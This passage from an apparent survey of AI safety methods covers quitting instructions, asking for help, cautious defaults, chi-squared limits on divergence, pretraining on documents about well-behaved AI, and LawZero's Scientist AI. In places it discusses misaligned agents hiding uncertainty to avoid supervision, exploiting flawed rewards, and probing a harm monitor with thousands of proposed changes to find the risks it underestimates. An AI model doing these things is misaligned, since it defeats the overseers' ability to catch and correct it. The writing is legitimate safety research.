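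A simpler fallback for a language-model agent is to quit the task. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools, and added an instruction to quit if, for example, they couldn't rule out negative consequences. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 3. With the instruction, safety rose by 0.40 on average, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This is encouraging for such a small change, but the experiment had no comparison prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful.

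Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can come close to a mentor's performance while asking the mentor for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. Their agent asks when its situation is too different from those it knows. This method requires an exact measure of how similar two situations are, and it requires that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. A log of an AI designing its successor could be a difficult case, because it looks much like an ordinary engineering log.

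Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. The proposal is therefore to train agents from the start to be uncertain about their objective, so that asking a supervisor helps them. This training is not meant to catch an agent that already has other aims.

### Making caution the default

Designers could also try to make a network cautious without detecting novelty. As inputs become less familiar, many networks drift towards the best constant prediction, which depends on the training loss. Kang and colleagues used this in image classification with ten categories. Their network predicted the reward for each choice instead of the category. The reward was +1 for the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer.

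A network that ignored the image would average a reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any category and 0 for declining, so its default is to decline. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy has no such default, because "decline" is never the correct label in its training data.

On four image datasets, the reward-predicting network and the classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the classifier, which almost never abstained. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available and that they don't fully know when networks revert to the default.

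To learn a cautious default, a base model would need training examples in which declining or asking is the best action, and ordinary web text contains few of them. The larger problem is that a prompt about an unprecedented situation still consists mostly of familiar words, so the model may never get close to that default.

### Other measures of distance

If a base model gives every action some probability when it is guessing, designers could at least measure the agent's distance from the base model in a way that makes rare actions harder to amplify. Total variation distance is a poor choice because moving 10% of the probability to another action adds the same distance whether the base model gave that action a probability of 0.3 or one in a trillion.

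Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence instead:

χ²(π‖β) = Σ π(a)²/β(a) − 1.

Raising an event's probability from p to 1 takes a KL divergence of ln(1/p) but a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1. For a one-in-a-million event, these are 13.8 and 999,999. The table shows the highest probability an agent could give to a single action under each limit, when each is just loose enough to allow a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

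| Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Chi-squared limit of 99 | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a result about flawed rewards. Suppose the measured reward has a correlation of r with the true reward over what the base policy does, and express gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

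true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The measured reward is r times the true reward plus a part uncorrelated with the true reward. The square root in the theorem is the most an agent at this divergence can gain from the uncorrelated part. If r is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. At a divergence of 99, the agent would need a measured gain of about 6 for the theorem to guarantee any true gain.

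The theorem applies to the states an agent visits and the actions it takes over time, rather than to its choice in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The best agents with a chi-squared limit on states and actions scored about −47,600 on true reward, compared with −72,600 for the base policy and −73,400 for agents with the usual KL penalty on actions.

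For a chatbot that gives single replies, the two ways of measuring divergence give the same result, and the benefit was much smaller. Chi-squared training reached a median true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the base policy. The version based on visited states also needs an extra network to estimate the divergence, and this network may be unreliable in unfamiliar states.

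A strict chi-squared limit can also exclude normal human behaviour. People's choices in the psychology experiments diverged from Llama's predictions by at least 14 nats over a hundred choices. The chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, so it would be over a million for the same choices. A limit of 99 on the whole sequence would therefore rule out an agent that acted exactly like a person. No measure of distance from the base model corrects the base model's mistakes. If the base model gives a harmful action a probability of 10% because it can't predict what humans would do, a chi-squared limit of 99 lets an agent take that action every time.

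### Changing what the model predicts

Adding pretraining documents about well-behaved AIs directly targets those mistakes. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, such documents reduced misaligned choices by base models from 45% to 9%. This is a large improvement when actions are sampled from the model. But if these were the probabilities in a single scenario, an agent that always made the misaligned choice would diverge by only 0.8 nats from the model trained without the documents and 2.4 nats from the model trained with them. If the agent were allowed to diverge by up to 10 nats, the documents would have to make misaligned actions thousands of times rarer for that limit to stop it.

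*The Case for Scientist AI*, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes a proposed system that would estimate the probability that a statement is true and use that as the safety signal, instead of the probability of a text. The system's training data would separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what somebody said. A story in which a machine betrays its makers would then be evidence that someone wrote it, and the system would not learn to continue the story in the machine's voice.

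Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate how much doing so raises the risk of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that giving this answer would cause harm, so it returns only "noprediction". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using the same kind of estimate to block or replace the dangerous actions of other AI agents. It adds that more research is needed on agents that hide their goals.

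Bengio says in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The case for this is mainly mathematical so far. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, argues that the training process gives the system no reason to shape its answers for their effects. LawZero says the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical tests.

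*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models, with limited success, to imitate a Bayesian agent that solves puzzles by asking questions. What the models learned did not transfer between the study's three families of puzzles, even though every puzzle was fully specified. Knowing what to ask in a situation no one has faced is presumably harder.

An honest estimate of harm can still be a guess. Suppose the Scientist AI gives a 2% probability that a proposed change to a successor's training code will make the successor disloyal, mainly because no similar change has been tried. A 1% threshold would block this change and probably most other work on successors. A 5% threshold would allow it, and an agent that proposed thousands of changes could find the ones whose risk the system underestimates most. Designers could reduce this danger by using the highest estimate of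 harm from any plausible theory, as the pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability, but the system would then also block many harmless changes.
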